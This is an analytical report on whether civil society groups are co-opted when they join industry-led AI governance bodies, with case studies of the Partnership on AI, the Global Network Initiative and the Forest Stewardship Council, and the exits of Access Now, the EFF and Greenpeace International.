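# Co-optation risk for civil society groups in industry-led AI safety initiatives

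## What co-optation is and how to tell whether it has happened

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write many of the safety rules they follow, either alone or through multi-stakeholder initiatives. In these initiatives, companies and civil society groups set or oversee standards together, sometimes with academics or governments. A civil society group is a non-profit organisation, independent of government and business, that speaks for a cause or for affected people, such as a consumer association, a human rights group or a trade union. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) counts at least 24 major AI companies that have pledged since 2016 to follow principles for AI. Some did so by public statement and some by joining a body such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016.

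An industry-led AI safety body might offer a seat to a children's rights group that has spent two years criticising its members' products. The group has good reasons to accept, since companies can agree a rule in months where a legislature may need years, the group knows about harms that engineers may never have seen, and one changed sentence in a draft could protect many users. It also has a good reason to refuse, because its name will appear on the body's website and a legislator who sees it there may conclude that the problem is being dealt with. If the companies gain that acceptance but change little of what the group objected to, they have co-opted it. The group has to choose before it knows the outcome, and even years later the two sides may disagree about what happened.

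### Selznick: a seat with power and a seat without

The standard account of co-optation comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity in the rural South. Selznick defined co-optation as an organisation absorbing new people or groups into its leadership or policy-making structure "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz's 1964 thesis, *Philip Selznick*). The Authority faced such a threat from the region's established agricultural interests, which could help or block its work. It spoke of a partnership with the people's own institutions, brought the agricultural leaders into its decision-making and made concessions to them.

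Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In the formal kind, an organisation that needs legitimacy or an orderly channel to the public appoints representatives, who share responsibility for its decisions without gaining much power over them. A consumer group on an advisory council is a likely example. Informal co-optation is a response to pressure from a particular centre of power that could seriously harm the organisation. The co-opted party influences policy, often without holding a title, as when a large customer threatens to cancel a contract and privately gets a safety rule rewritten.

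When campaigners accuse a colleague of having been co-opted, they mean formal co-optation, in which a group gets a place but no power. Informal co-optation is therefore close to the opposite. For a group invited to join an initiative, Selznick's distinction shifts attention from the seat to what the group could do if the companies ignored it. This is usually called leverage, the power to make a company do what it otherwise would not, through votes, contracts, buyers, publicity, law or the threat to leave.

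Selznick also thought that cooperation binds both partners more than they expect. Each side makes commitments, the line between their memberships blurs, and leaders may have to justify their own organisation's separate existence. A careful leader should ask, as Betz puts it, "Cooperation for what and with whom and at what price?"

Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) describes co-optation as the capture of a participatory exercise by a few dominant actors, usually for commercial output or legitimacy, which is close to Selznick's definition. But one of its examples is the charge that technology magnates talk up the risk of human extinction from AI to distract lawmakers from present harms. If true, that charge describes lobbying rather than co-optation, because no critics were given a seat.

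### Gamson: acceptance and new advantages

Selznick explains why an organisation would co-opt a critic, and the sociologist William Gamson offers a way to tell whether the critic gained anything. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) reports that he judged their success by two tests. A group passed the test of acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It passed the test of new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or afterwards. A group could pass both tests, only one or neither, so there are four possible outcomes.

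| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

Co-optation occurs when a company accepts a group but grants no new advantages. Preemption is the reverse, as when a company tightens its rules without ever engaging with the group that pressed for the change. It deserves more attention in debates about whether to join industry initiatives, because it shows that a group can win from outside. For the users the rules protect, preemption may be as good as full response, in which the company both accepts the group and grants new advantages.

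In Fuller's summary of the research, 49 percent of Gamson's groups won most or all of the new advantages they sought. This figure doesn't measure how common co-optation was. Giugni points out that Gamson made little use of the four-way typology in the statistical work, which mostly analyzed acceptance and advantages separately. The book is therefore more useful for defining co-optation than for estimating how often it happens.

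Critics of the study questioned whether groups' own features and tactics explained their success, a problem that also applies to AI bodies. The sociologist Morris Zelditch objected in 1978 that success also depends on outside forces. Jack Goldstone then reanalysed the same groups, found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and argued that the arrival of broad national crises mattered instead. Other reanalyses that Giugni reviews came closer to Gamson's conclusions and found, for instance, that groups did better when they avoided internal splits and did not try to displace their opponents. The dispute was never fully settled, but it is a reason not to credit a group with a rule just because the rule appeared after it joined. The company may have written the rule because of a scandal, a lawsuit or a bill in the legislature, and would have done so without the group. The result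 of joining has to be compared with what would have happened had the group stayed out.

### How a certification scheme works

In forestry, fishing and clothing, civil society groups have often worked through certification schemes, which are stronger than a shared statement of principles. A certification scheme combines a standard, an audit against it and a label for those who pass. The details vary, but a coffee growers' cooperative that wants a label for decent working conditions would go through roughly these steps.

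The scheme owner, often a non-profit with companies and civil society groups among its members, first has to write the standard. iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 17067:2013*, a summary of an international standard on product certification, makes the owner responsible for developing, documenting and improving the scheme. Owners typically fund this work through grants, membership dues and charges on the label. The civil society groups contribute staff time, which can be the largest cost for a small group.

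The scheme owner usually leaves farm inspections to a certifier, a separate firm that audits the applicant and decides whether it may use the label. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. An accreditation body can formally recognise that a certifier works to international standards, normally for a fee that the certifier pays. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory, though a scheme owner may require it.

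The cooperative then chooses a certifier to audit it, signs a contract and pays the bill. For example, *Invoicing Process 2026 v1* (2026), from the British certifier ISOQAR, sets out invoices to the client over a three-year cycle, with a standard recertification fee of £395 before tax. A certifier thus earns its income from the firms it audits, and one that fails too many of them may lose business to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation discourages such leniency, as does the certifier's interest in keeping its certificates credible.

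If the cooperative passes the audit, it may put the label on its sacks, often for a licence fee. A shopper may pay a little more for labelled coffee, but a supermarket chain that stocks nothing else matters far more, because it makes failing an audit expensive. If no buyer cares about the label, a grower who dislikes the auditor's findings can simply leave the scheme.

A group that influences the text of a standard therefore influences only one part of the scheme. In its code of good practice, ISEAL (2023), an association of sustainability schemes, treats writing standards, assurance (checking compliance) and claims (what a company may say about its status) as separate functions. A group could get every clause it wants and still find that audits don't enforce them.

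In AI initiatives, members usually agree on principles or a code, and each company then reports on its own conduct or does not report at all. There is seldom an independent certifier, an audit that a company can fail, or a label that it can lose, so a hospital or school buying AI systems generally has no mark to require in its contracts. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI, which certifiers audit companies against. But it covers a company's management system, and a certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

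This gap changes what a civil society group contributes. The coffee scheme reassures the public with its label, but an AI body without one has to rely on its list of members, and most of the reassurance comes from the best-known critics on that list.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Selznick, Gamson and the mechanics of certification together suggest four questions:

1. What changed in the standard or in conduct?
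2. What did the companies gain from the group's name?
3. What could the group refuse or enforce?
4. Who paid?

The first evidence of whether a group changed an initiative is the draft from before it joined, the final text, and a record of what it asked for and did not get. Companies' conduct should be checked separately, because a company can sign a stricter text and carry on as before. The best evidence of what would have happened without the group is often a comparable company outside the initiative. If that company adopted the same rule in the same year, the group's participation probably made little difference.

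Companies benefit from a group's name when they cite it in press releases, sales documents and, above all, testimony against a bill. That benefit does not prove co-optation, because an endorsement is what a group has to trade. A company also has some reason to leave its critic independent, since praise from a group it controls carries little weight. Martin Luther King worked with President Lyndon Johnson on voting rights while leading marches that put pressure on him, and later opposed him over Vietnam. Johnson gained support among Black voters, and King's movement gained the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Gamson's terms that was a full response, and King's visible independence was part of what made the alliance valuable.

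A group can have the power to refuse or enforce through a vote that blocks a decision, a contract that a court will uphold, a right to publish dissent, or buyers who will follow its advice. A group with none of these can still resign publicly or refuse to renew its membership. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI this way in 2020. Leaving hurts an initiative only if outsiders are paying attention, so a famous group gains more power from being able to leave than an obscure one does.

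Money matters in both the certifier's fee and the group's own budget. A group that gets part of its income from the companies it criticises may soften its criticism without being asked to. But if nobody pays for attendance, seats go to organisations that can spare a full-time employee, which probably excludes small groups from poor countries.

### An invented example

A group can be satisfied on all of this and still not know whether to accept, mainly because of how accepting would affect legislation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed law would score 80 out of 100 for the protection it gives and has a 30% chance of passing. If it fails, only the companies' voluntary standard remains, which scores 40 if the group stays out. Expected protection if the group stays out is the average of the two scores, weighted by their chances: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52.

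| Choice | Chance of the law | Score of the voluntary standard | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 30% | 40 | 52 |
| Join and win a large change | 10% | 55 | 57.5 |
| Join and win a small change | 5% | 45 | 46.75 |

Joining makes the law less likely in both cases, because legislators see that a critic is taking part and turn to other issues. In the middle row, the law's probability falls by 20 points, but the outcome is still better than if the group had stayed out. In the bottom row, the group gains five points on the standard but leaves the public worse off than if it had done nothing. It could still truthfully report that its participation had improved the rules.

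The group's negotiators can also use these figures to set a target. Staying out is worth 52, so joining is better if it secures a voluntary standard above 52, even if it leaves the law no chance of passing. Below 52, the choice depends on how likely the law is to pass if the group joins. With a standard of 45, that chance must be more than 20% for joining to be better.

Nobody knows these probabilities, and people inside a negotiation are likely to overrate what they are achieving, just as campaigners outside are likely to overrate their bill. The example also assumes that companies comply. If they follow the improved standard of 55 so loosely that it protects people only as well as a 45 would, the middle row falls to 48.5 and joining becomes a mistake. A voluntary standard also binds only the companies that sign it, and they can rewrite it later. Two other considerations favor joining. A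 standard may protect people this year, while a law might take five years. Legislators also sometimes copy a voluntary standard into statute, in which case a group that raised the standard has improved the law as well.

The example also assumes that the seat stays empty if the group refuses. Suppose instead that the companies give it to a more pliable organisation, which leaves the standard at 40 while its presence cuts the law's chance of passing to 10%. Expected protection is then 44, which is lower than the 46.75 from even the small change in the bottom row. This argument for accepting can be correct, but any group that wants to accept can make it, so it needs evidence that a replacement exists and that legislators would take the replacement seriously.

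## The Partnership on AI and Access Now's resignation

Access Now, which defends human rights online, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. The Partnership's rules address several common concerns about company-funded initiatives. Both organizations gave public explanations, and the Partnership has since produced enough work to check them against.

### A board split in half

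Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in September 2016, according to *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's tenth-anniversary timeline. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* instead names a coalition of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions as the founders. The timeline seems closer to what happened. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined with Human Rights Watch and UNICEF in an early expansion, according to Digital Watch's *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives*. Apple took a board seat in January 2017, as THE Journal's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported. The board then had six company directors and six non-profit directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy.

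The Partnership on AI's bylaws still require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and the board must approve each new partner. Companies' main contributions go to general running costs, and the Partnership does not treat them as payment for any programme. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects.

These rules make it hard for a company to buy a favourable report or outvote the non-profits, but they do less for campaigning groups than they may seem to. Because academics and funders count towards the non-profit half, campaigners can hold far fewer than half the seats. A director from a human rights group has no more say over a project's conclusions than a director from Amazon. Most importantly, the rules do not oblige member companies to follow recommendations, so an equal vote matters much less than it would in a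 body that could order companies to act.

The Partnership on AI had just over 100 members in 2020 and now has more than 150 in at least 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* records thirteen new members that year, and five more joined in April 2026, including the law firm DLA Piper and the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing AI's economic gains. In March 2026 Jatin Aythora of the BBC's research department succeeded Apple's Jerremy Holland as chair, with vice-chairs from the bank Capital One and the AI Equity Lab. Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers' rights, joined the board in August 2025 alongside directors from Google DeepMind and IBM.

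Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue in its 2025 accounts, and philanthropy supplied the other 47%. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, it took in $9.02 million and spent $8.37 million in 2024. This was its first surplus after five years of deficits, during which its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. A company that cannot earmark its gift can still decline to repeat it, and losing that money would hurt an organization in this financial position.

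The rule against earmarking also applies only to "primary" corporate funding. In December 2024 Microsoft gave money earmarked for an international council of experts to advise the Partnership on emerging topics and on its agenda (Partnership on AI, 2024). The council was intended partly to strengthen the Partnership's independence. Funding the council does not amount to buying its advice, but the gift shows that a company can choose which parts of the organisation grow.

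### Two complaints in one letter

Access Now joined with expectations that the Partnership was never likely to meet. When it announced its membership, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It described ethical principles as only a first step and said that binding rules, both new and existing, had to back them up. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, already sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, and Access Now hoped to continue that work on a larger scale.

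Access Now resigned about a year later. In its letter, the group wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or encourage them to consult civil society systematically.

In the rest of the letter, Access Now said it wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody may pursue. It rejected approaches based on ethics, on degrees of risk or on sandboxes, where companies test products under relaxed rules. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it recognised that the Partnership's publications would never match that position.

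Only the complaint about influence, if it is right, would make this a case of co-optation in Gamson's table. The disagreement over aims could have arisen even in a fair organisation. Amazon and Microsoft were members and, as VentureBeat (2020) pointed out, among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. An organisation that seeks consensus among its members was not going to recommend banning a product that two of them sold, and Access Now could have predicted this before it joined.

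The letter makes a stronger case about aims than about influence. It gives no example of a company weakening a draft, refusing a recommendation or ignoring advice. The claim that the companies' attitudes did not change therefore rests on Access Now's impression after a year as a member. Access Now was better placed than any outsider to judge this and may well have been right, but outsiders cannot test its impression.

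The two complaints overlap at one point. The Partnership opposed some uses of AI outright, including algorithms that help decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. In 2020 it also criticised a tool that the US Bureau of Prisons used to choose prisoners for early release. On facial recognition, it published an educational resource but took no position. This is what one would expect if members' commercial interests limited the positions it could take, but two examples are too few to establish that they did.

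### The Partnership's reply and the members who stayed

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She saw early signs of progress in the "incremental choices" of its corporate members. She cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and work on fairness and transparency that she believed had influenced several companies, which she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

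This reply has the same weakness as the letter. Entering a research contest requires little of a large company, and nobody can check the conduct of an unnamed company. Lyons's point about time was reasonable in 2020 but is a weaker defence six years later.

Other members' conduct is a better argument for staying. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the EFF all belonged to the Partnership in October 2020, and all three had led or supported bans on facial recognition in cities, states or Congress. In June 2020, during mass protests against police racism, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to facial recognition sales to American police. The Partnership had taken no position, so this looks like Gamson's preemption, in which outsiders win a change without gaining a seat. But some of the groups pressing from outside were also members, so the two roles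 were evidently compatible.

The Partnership publishes its members' names but rarely discloses which of them contributed to a policy paper, according to VentureBeat. By staying on the list of partners, the ACLU may therefore lend weight to papers that it had no part in.

Groups that joined more recently emphasise reach. In the announcement of the Windfall Trust's membership, its founder, Adrian Brown, called the Partnership "one of the few organisations" able to turn concern about AI's economic effects into coordinated action. Scott Hale of Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, praised the Partnership's clear guidance on disclosing AI-generated media. Both were explaining a decision to take part, so their statements are better evidence of what groups hope to gain from the Partnership than of what they actually gain.

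The ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19 and WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, were still on the partner list for 2025. The EFF, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch were not. The list does not include reasons, and a group may let its membership lapse for lack of staff or in protest. The Partnership on AI acknowledged in July 2026 that the cost of attending gatherings on AI governance, "including our own", is often prohibitive for civil society groups and for participants from the Global South.

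Access Now's exit does not seem to have harmed the Partnership much, since its membership has grown by about half. When Greenpeace International left the Forest Stewardship Council in 2018, it could at least cast doubt on a label that buyers relied on, whereas the Partnership had no such label.

### What the Partnership's work changed

The Partnership's publications since 2020 are a fairer test of the complaint about influence than anything either side said at the time.

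The Partnership on AI's best-known product is a framework for synthetic media, which are images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS and three AI media start-ups backed it at its launch in February 2023, according to the Partnership's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, and the number of backers eventually reached 18.

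Under the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), signers agree to join a community of practice and to contribute a case example each year. The Partnership writes that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations". The recommendations are also loosely worded. Companies that build AI tools should "make best efforts" to embed hidden signals that identify synthetic content. Platforms should disclose such content when they "confidently detect" it, so a platform could justify labeling very little by saying it was rarely confident.

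The requirement to write a case study did have some effect. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* confirms that the Partnership required one from all 18 signers. Some of the case studies are informative. CBC explained why it decided not to use AI to conceal a news source's identity, and the video company Synthesia described refusing to generate certain misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency.

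Others were vaguer about hard decisions. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) reviewed the first 11 cases for the Partnership, where both work, and concluded that a voluntary exercise would probably not be enough to get organisations to share such decisions at scale. Their *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) recommended internal audits and asked organisations to "consider" third-party verification for high-stakes uses. It also urged governments to consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections, which is some evidence that the Partnership does not present its own work as a substitute for law.

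TikTok makes the most specific claim to have changed its practice. It introduced a policy requiring creators to disclose realistic AI-generated content, along with a switch for doing so. According to TikTok's own account in the Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the framework supplied examples of harmful uses and TikTok responded to its advice on disclosure. The framework may well have improved the policy, but TikTok was also under pressure from regulators and would probably have written some labelling policy anyway.

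Outside tests of the labels are discouraging. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them (33%). It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. The table shows the results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* and whether each platform's owner had backed the framework.

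| Platform | Owner backed the framework? | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes (Microsoft) | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes (Google) | about 50% |
| TikTok | Yes | about a third |
| Instagram | Yes (Meta) | 14% (15 of 105) |

Pinterest, the only platform that had not signed the framework, tied for the best result. One company is a small comparison group, but if signing had made a large difference, Pinterest should have done worse.

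The Partnership may deserve more credit. Labels work best when AI tools attach a standard signal that every platform can read. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled all the content from OpenAI's models in the March test. According to the Partnership on AI, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains one such standard, grew out of conversations among the Partnership's members in 2019. If so, the Partnership may have helped Pinterest too, a benefit that a comparison between signers and non-signers would miss. It would have come from companies and engineers meeting regularly, and it is harder to say what the civil society members added.

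The Partnership's 2023 guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, is weaker evidence. Its safety advice varies with a model's capabilities and how the developer releases it. The timeline lists no company that adopted the guidance. It does credit Google DeepMind with adopting recommendations in 2022 on hiring the people who label and clean training data, which is probably the clearest change in conduct on the list. It also records that Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when it released a language model called OPT-175B, but the citation shows only that somebody at Meta had read the norms. As a check on the foundation model guidance, the Partnership has published a progress report on how developers document their models' effects after release. The report is useful research but does not bind anyone.

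The Partnership contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It took part in all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts. The European Commission approved the code in August 2025. According to the Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, the final text reflects most of its recommendations. The Partnership also listed what it still wanted, including more guidance on what developers should publish and legal protection for outside evaluators, which makes its claim easier to assess than most.

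The Partnership's share of the credit remains uncertain. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, many of whom must have made similar requests, and the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). The Partnership had welcomed the code, and most of its founding companies signed it, but Meta, a founder and funder, was free to refuse and did so.

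Companies founded the Partnership and still provide about half its money, yet in 2026 Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund, included it among the civil society organisations in its first round of grants. An official who wants to hear from civil society could count the Partnership as part of it and feel less need to invite Access Now.

In July 2026 the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field of responsible AI had enough principles and that "what it lacks is proof." The Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public tracker, due to open in spring 2027, in which organisations will record their actions and results. It also announced an annual report to assess whether those actions work, with a working group that will include people from outside the partner network. The plan is a serious attempt to answer the question Access Now raised in 2020. But the companies will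 supply the tracker entries themselves, so the plan's value will depend on whether the assessors can demand evidence and publish a finding that a funder dislikes.

### The Global Network Initiative and the EFF's exit

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has a stronger check on its member companies. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors to protect free expression and privacy when governments order companies to censor users or hand over their data. Independent assessors periodically examine each company's policies and a selection of real cases, such as a government's demand for a user's emails. The company chooses its assessor from those GNI has accredited. GNI's board, which includes civil society groups, academics and investors as well as companies, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles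 and improving over time.

Civil society members of GNI therefore have a formal part in judging each company's conduct, which Access Now lacked. But most of what the assessors find stays confidential, and companies are judged on effort and improvement rather than against a fixed standard. GNI has also begun to work on AI, and in February 2026 it co-hosted a meeting in New Delhi that discussed risk assessments and self-certification as ways to hold AI developers accountable, according to *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026).

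The EFF, a member of GNI from the start, resigned in October 2013. Four months earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed how the US National Security Agency obtained data from large internet companies, including some GNI members. American law forbade the companies to discuss secret orders, even with an assessor. The EFF accepted that many people in the industry disliked this secrecy, but it would no longer sign joint statements without knowing what the companies had been forced to do, and it doubted that even an independent audit would find out. In January 2014 GNI announced that its board had found Google, Microsoft and Yahoo compliant with its principles. This could not resolve the EFF's concern, because the assessors could not see the secret orders.

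The EFF could say exactly what was wrong because GNI had a procedure that could fail in a specific way. The EFF did not object to GNI's aims or accuse the companies of ignoring civil society. Access Now could describe only a general lack of effect because it had no such procedure to point to.

A few years after leaving GNI, the EFF joined the Partnership on AI, where nobody assessed the companies. The two decisions are compatible, because GNI membership involved vouching for companies' conduct, while joining the Partnership mostly meant taking part in discussions. A group that cannot verify what companies do may reasonably prefer the weaker body, provided that outsiders do not mistake its membership for approval.

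## The Forest Stewardship Council and Greenpeace International's exit

Civil society groups have more formal power in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) than in the Partnership on AI or GNI. They can block changes to a standard that buyers rely on and that auditors check compliance with. Greenpeace International helped found the FSC and held this power for about 25 years before giving it up.

### Three chambers and three vetoes

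At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect the world's forests. The next year, environmental groups, social groups and timber businesses launched the Forest Stewardship Council. *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Moog, Spicer and Boehm, 2015) calls it an experiment in regulation without the state. The environmental groups wanted forestry rules that governments had not supplied. Retailers such as IKEA, a founding member, wanted to assure customers that their wood came from well-managed forests. A label could serve both aims as long as shoppers and campaigners trusted it.

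The Council owns the standard and leaves the audits to certifiers. The certifiers also issue "chain of custody" certificates to sawmills, printers and other firms that handle certified wood before it reaches the shop.

Each member of the Council joins an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. Companies sit in the economic chamber, while trade unions and human rights groups sit in the social one. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has, with half going to members from richer countries and half to members from poorer ones. A motion needs 66.66% of the total vote and a majority within each chamber, according to FSC's *Voting* (2025).

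Two chambers voting unanimously would reach 66.67%, just over the threshold, so the overall majority alone would hardly protect the third chamber. Requiring a majority in each chamber protects it, and lets half of one chamber, or about 17% of the total vote, stop a proposal that every other member supports. This requirement suits a group defending a strong standard much better than one trying to repair a weak standard, because most companies voting together can block a stronger rule just as most environmental members can block a weaker one.

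### Two rules that cost companies something

Environmental groups used their position to win at least two rules that companies would probably not have chosen. In 2014 members voted to protect intact forest landscapes, which are large areas without roads or settlements. Certified companies had to set aside 80% of any such landscape inside their concessions, according to *FSC GA* (2025) by ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association. ATIBT considered the rule untenable because some companies would have had to protect more than half of their land.

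Under the other rule, the Policy for Association, a company can lose access to the label because another part of its corporate group destroys forests or abuses people's rights, even if the forests it wants to certify are well managed. The Council cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), one of Indonesia's largest paper producers, in 2007, and APP's competitor APRIL has been outside the system since 2013. In 2024, APP signed an agreement to remedy past harm and work towards readmission. It probably wouldn't have done that after 17 years if the label had no commercial value.

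FSC (2018) credited Greenpeace International with contributing to both the policy and the protection of intact forests. In Gamson's terms, the companies had accepted the group and granted new advantages.

Moog and colleagues judge the Council as a whole less favourably. They find that it brought companies and campaigners together to write new standards, but did not transform commercial forestry or halt tropical deforestation. Halting deforestation is a very demanding test for a voluntary timber label, since farmers clear much of the forest that is lost. The failure to transform forestry is a more serious criticism. Moog and colleagues attribute this failure to market forces and to the unequal resources of companies and campaigning groups.

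### Pressures that the vote did not control

A large retailer can use a label only if there is enough certified wood to fill its shelves, so the Council had a strong reason to grow quickly. It had about 8,000 certificates in 2008 and more than 22,000 by 2011. The company that supervises its certifiers had three programme managers for this work in both years, so each manager's load rose from roughly 2,700 certificates to more than 7,300. Some stakeholders had already complained in 2008 that three people could not deal with the backlog of disputed certificates.

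Certifiers compete for clients who pay them directly. At the 2017 General Assembly, members passed a motion to examine threats to the integrity of the system, after discussions about a "race to the bottom" among certifiers. The Council commissioned a report, which acknowledged the problem and recommended more research. In 2021 the Council left the payment system unchanged, citing higher costs and the risk that few companies would take part, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime, is among the Council's harshest critics. The episode is still a useful warning for anyone negotiating a seat elsewhere, because civil society members won the vote but received only a report.

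The Council also had to decide how much certified wood a certified product must contain. Paper mills buy fibre from many suppliers, and requiring all of it to be certified would have excluded most mills. The "FSC Mix" label allows a product to combine certified material with "controlled wood", uncertified wood that has passed a more basic check for problems such as illegal logging. The compromise made the FSC label much more common in shops, but shoppers could easily miss the difference between FSC Mix and "FSC 100%".

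Finally, members with equal votes may not have equal time to take part. A paper company can pay specialists to follow every draft, while an environmental group may have one forestry campaigner who also works on other subjects. The Council has made voting easier by letting members vote online or appoint a proxy, as FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) provides, but getting a motion passed still takes far more work than voting. Joeri Zwerts, a Utrecht University biologist who got a motion through the assembly in 2025, had spent a great deal of time over the previous six months discussing it with Indigenous peoples, unions, governments and conservation groups.

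### Greenpeace International leaves

In October 2008 Fern, a European group that campaigns on forests and the people who live in them, joined Greenpeace, a Swedish conservation society and several timber industry organisations in a public statement on how the Council could regain its credibility. Fern withdrew its membership in June 2011, before Greenpeace International left.

Greenpeace International (2018) announced on 26 March that it would not renew its FSC membership or join any other timber certification scheme. Matt Daggett, who led its forest campaign, said that the label could protect people and forests when certifiers applied it well, but "we no longer have confidence that FSC alone can consistently guarantee enough protection". In *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group*, Wright (2018) reported for the Associated Press that Greenpeace thought the Council had succeeded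 in some regions but was failing where corruption was high and civil society weak. The Council's voting rules could do little about this, because an auditor who visits for a few days depends on local people to report abuses, and in such places they may be afraid to.

Unlike Access Now, Daggett also made a demand that outsiders could check. He wanted certification schemes to publish their assessment reports and maps of the areas that supply their wood, so that other groups could monitor them. A campaigner could compare the maps with satellite images to see whether a company had logged outside its boundaries.

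The exit was only partial, because national offices could decide for themselves and Greenpeace's offices in Canada, the United States and New Zealand remained members. Greenpeace International also continued to advise companies that needed new wood to buy "100% FSC", with extra checks of their own. It probably had no better label to recommend, but the advice greatly weakened the threat because it told large buyers, who were best placed to make the Council change, to keep buying.

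In its reply, FSC described itself as Greenpeace International's "only choice for forest management certification". It argued that protecting forests also requires managing them responsibly, and that the exit would not alter the balance among the chambers. The last point was correct. The environmental chamber still had a third of the votes, so Greenpeace International's influence passed to the chamber's remaining members, whatever their views.

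The Council told reporters that few organisations could match its transparency and that it was developing digital tools to make its certificates more credible. In October 2021 critics were still asking for public maps of logging concessions and the conservation areas inside them. The Council required public summaries of forest inspections, but not of chain of custody audits or reviews of certifiers' head offices.

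The case of Korindo, a Korean-Indonesian company, went further. Mighty Earth, an American campaign group, complained to the Council in 2017 that Korindo was clearing rainforest in Papua for logging and palm oil. The Council was already investigating when Greenpeace International left five months later. In July 2021 the Council announced that it would end its association with Korindo. This was a real sanction, but Greenpeace International's exit deserves little credit for it.

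### The 2021 letter and the 2022 votes

The critics made their demands on maps and audits in an open letter, Earthsight's *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC* (2021). The 33 signatories included Fern, Global Witness, the Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace's offices in Indonesia and Russia. Some were members of the Council and others had never joined. They wanted companies to pay certifiers through an independent account, an end to FSC Mix, and a system to trace every certified product back to its forest.

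The groups also wrote that the Council had usually expelled companies only after outside investigations and press coverage. If so, the Policy for Association depended on both the members who had won the rule inside the Council and the groups without a seat that supplied much of the evidence for enforcing it.

At the next assembly, in Bali in October 2022, members voted on several related reforms. Earthsight published how the chambers voted.

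| Motion | Support overall | Economic chamber against | Would it have passed on the overall vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace certified wood through the supply chain | 74% | 54% | Yes |
| Require holders of chain of custody certificates to handle some certified wood | 69% | 74% | Yes |
| Review the culture of the Council's headquarters | 52% | 71% | No |

Earthsight attributes all three defeats to the economic chamber's veto. That is true of the first two, but the headquarters motion would have fallen well short of two-thirds even without the veto. On tracing, a swing of about 5 points among the companies would have changed the result, so the economic chamber was much more divided than one would expect from the word "veto".

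The social and environmental chambers used the same power to block a proposal that won 73% of the vote in the economic chamber. The proposal, from a board member, would have added new grounds for expelling members, and Earthsight saw it as a way to remove the groups that had signed its letter. Its defeat protected members' freedom to criticise the Council publicly, which is an important part of any group's leverage.

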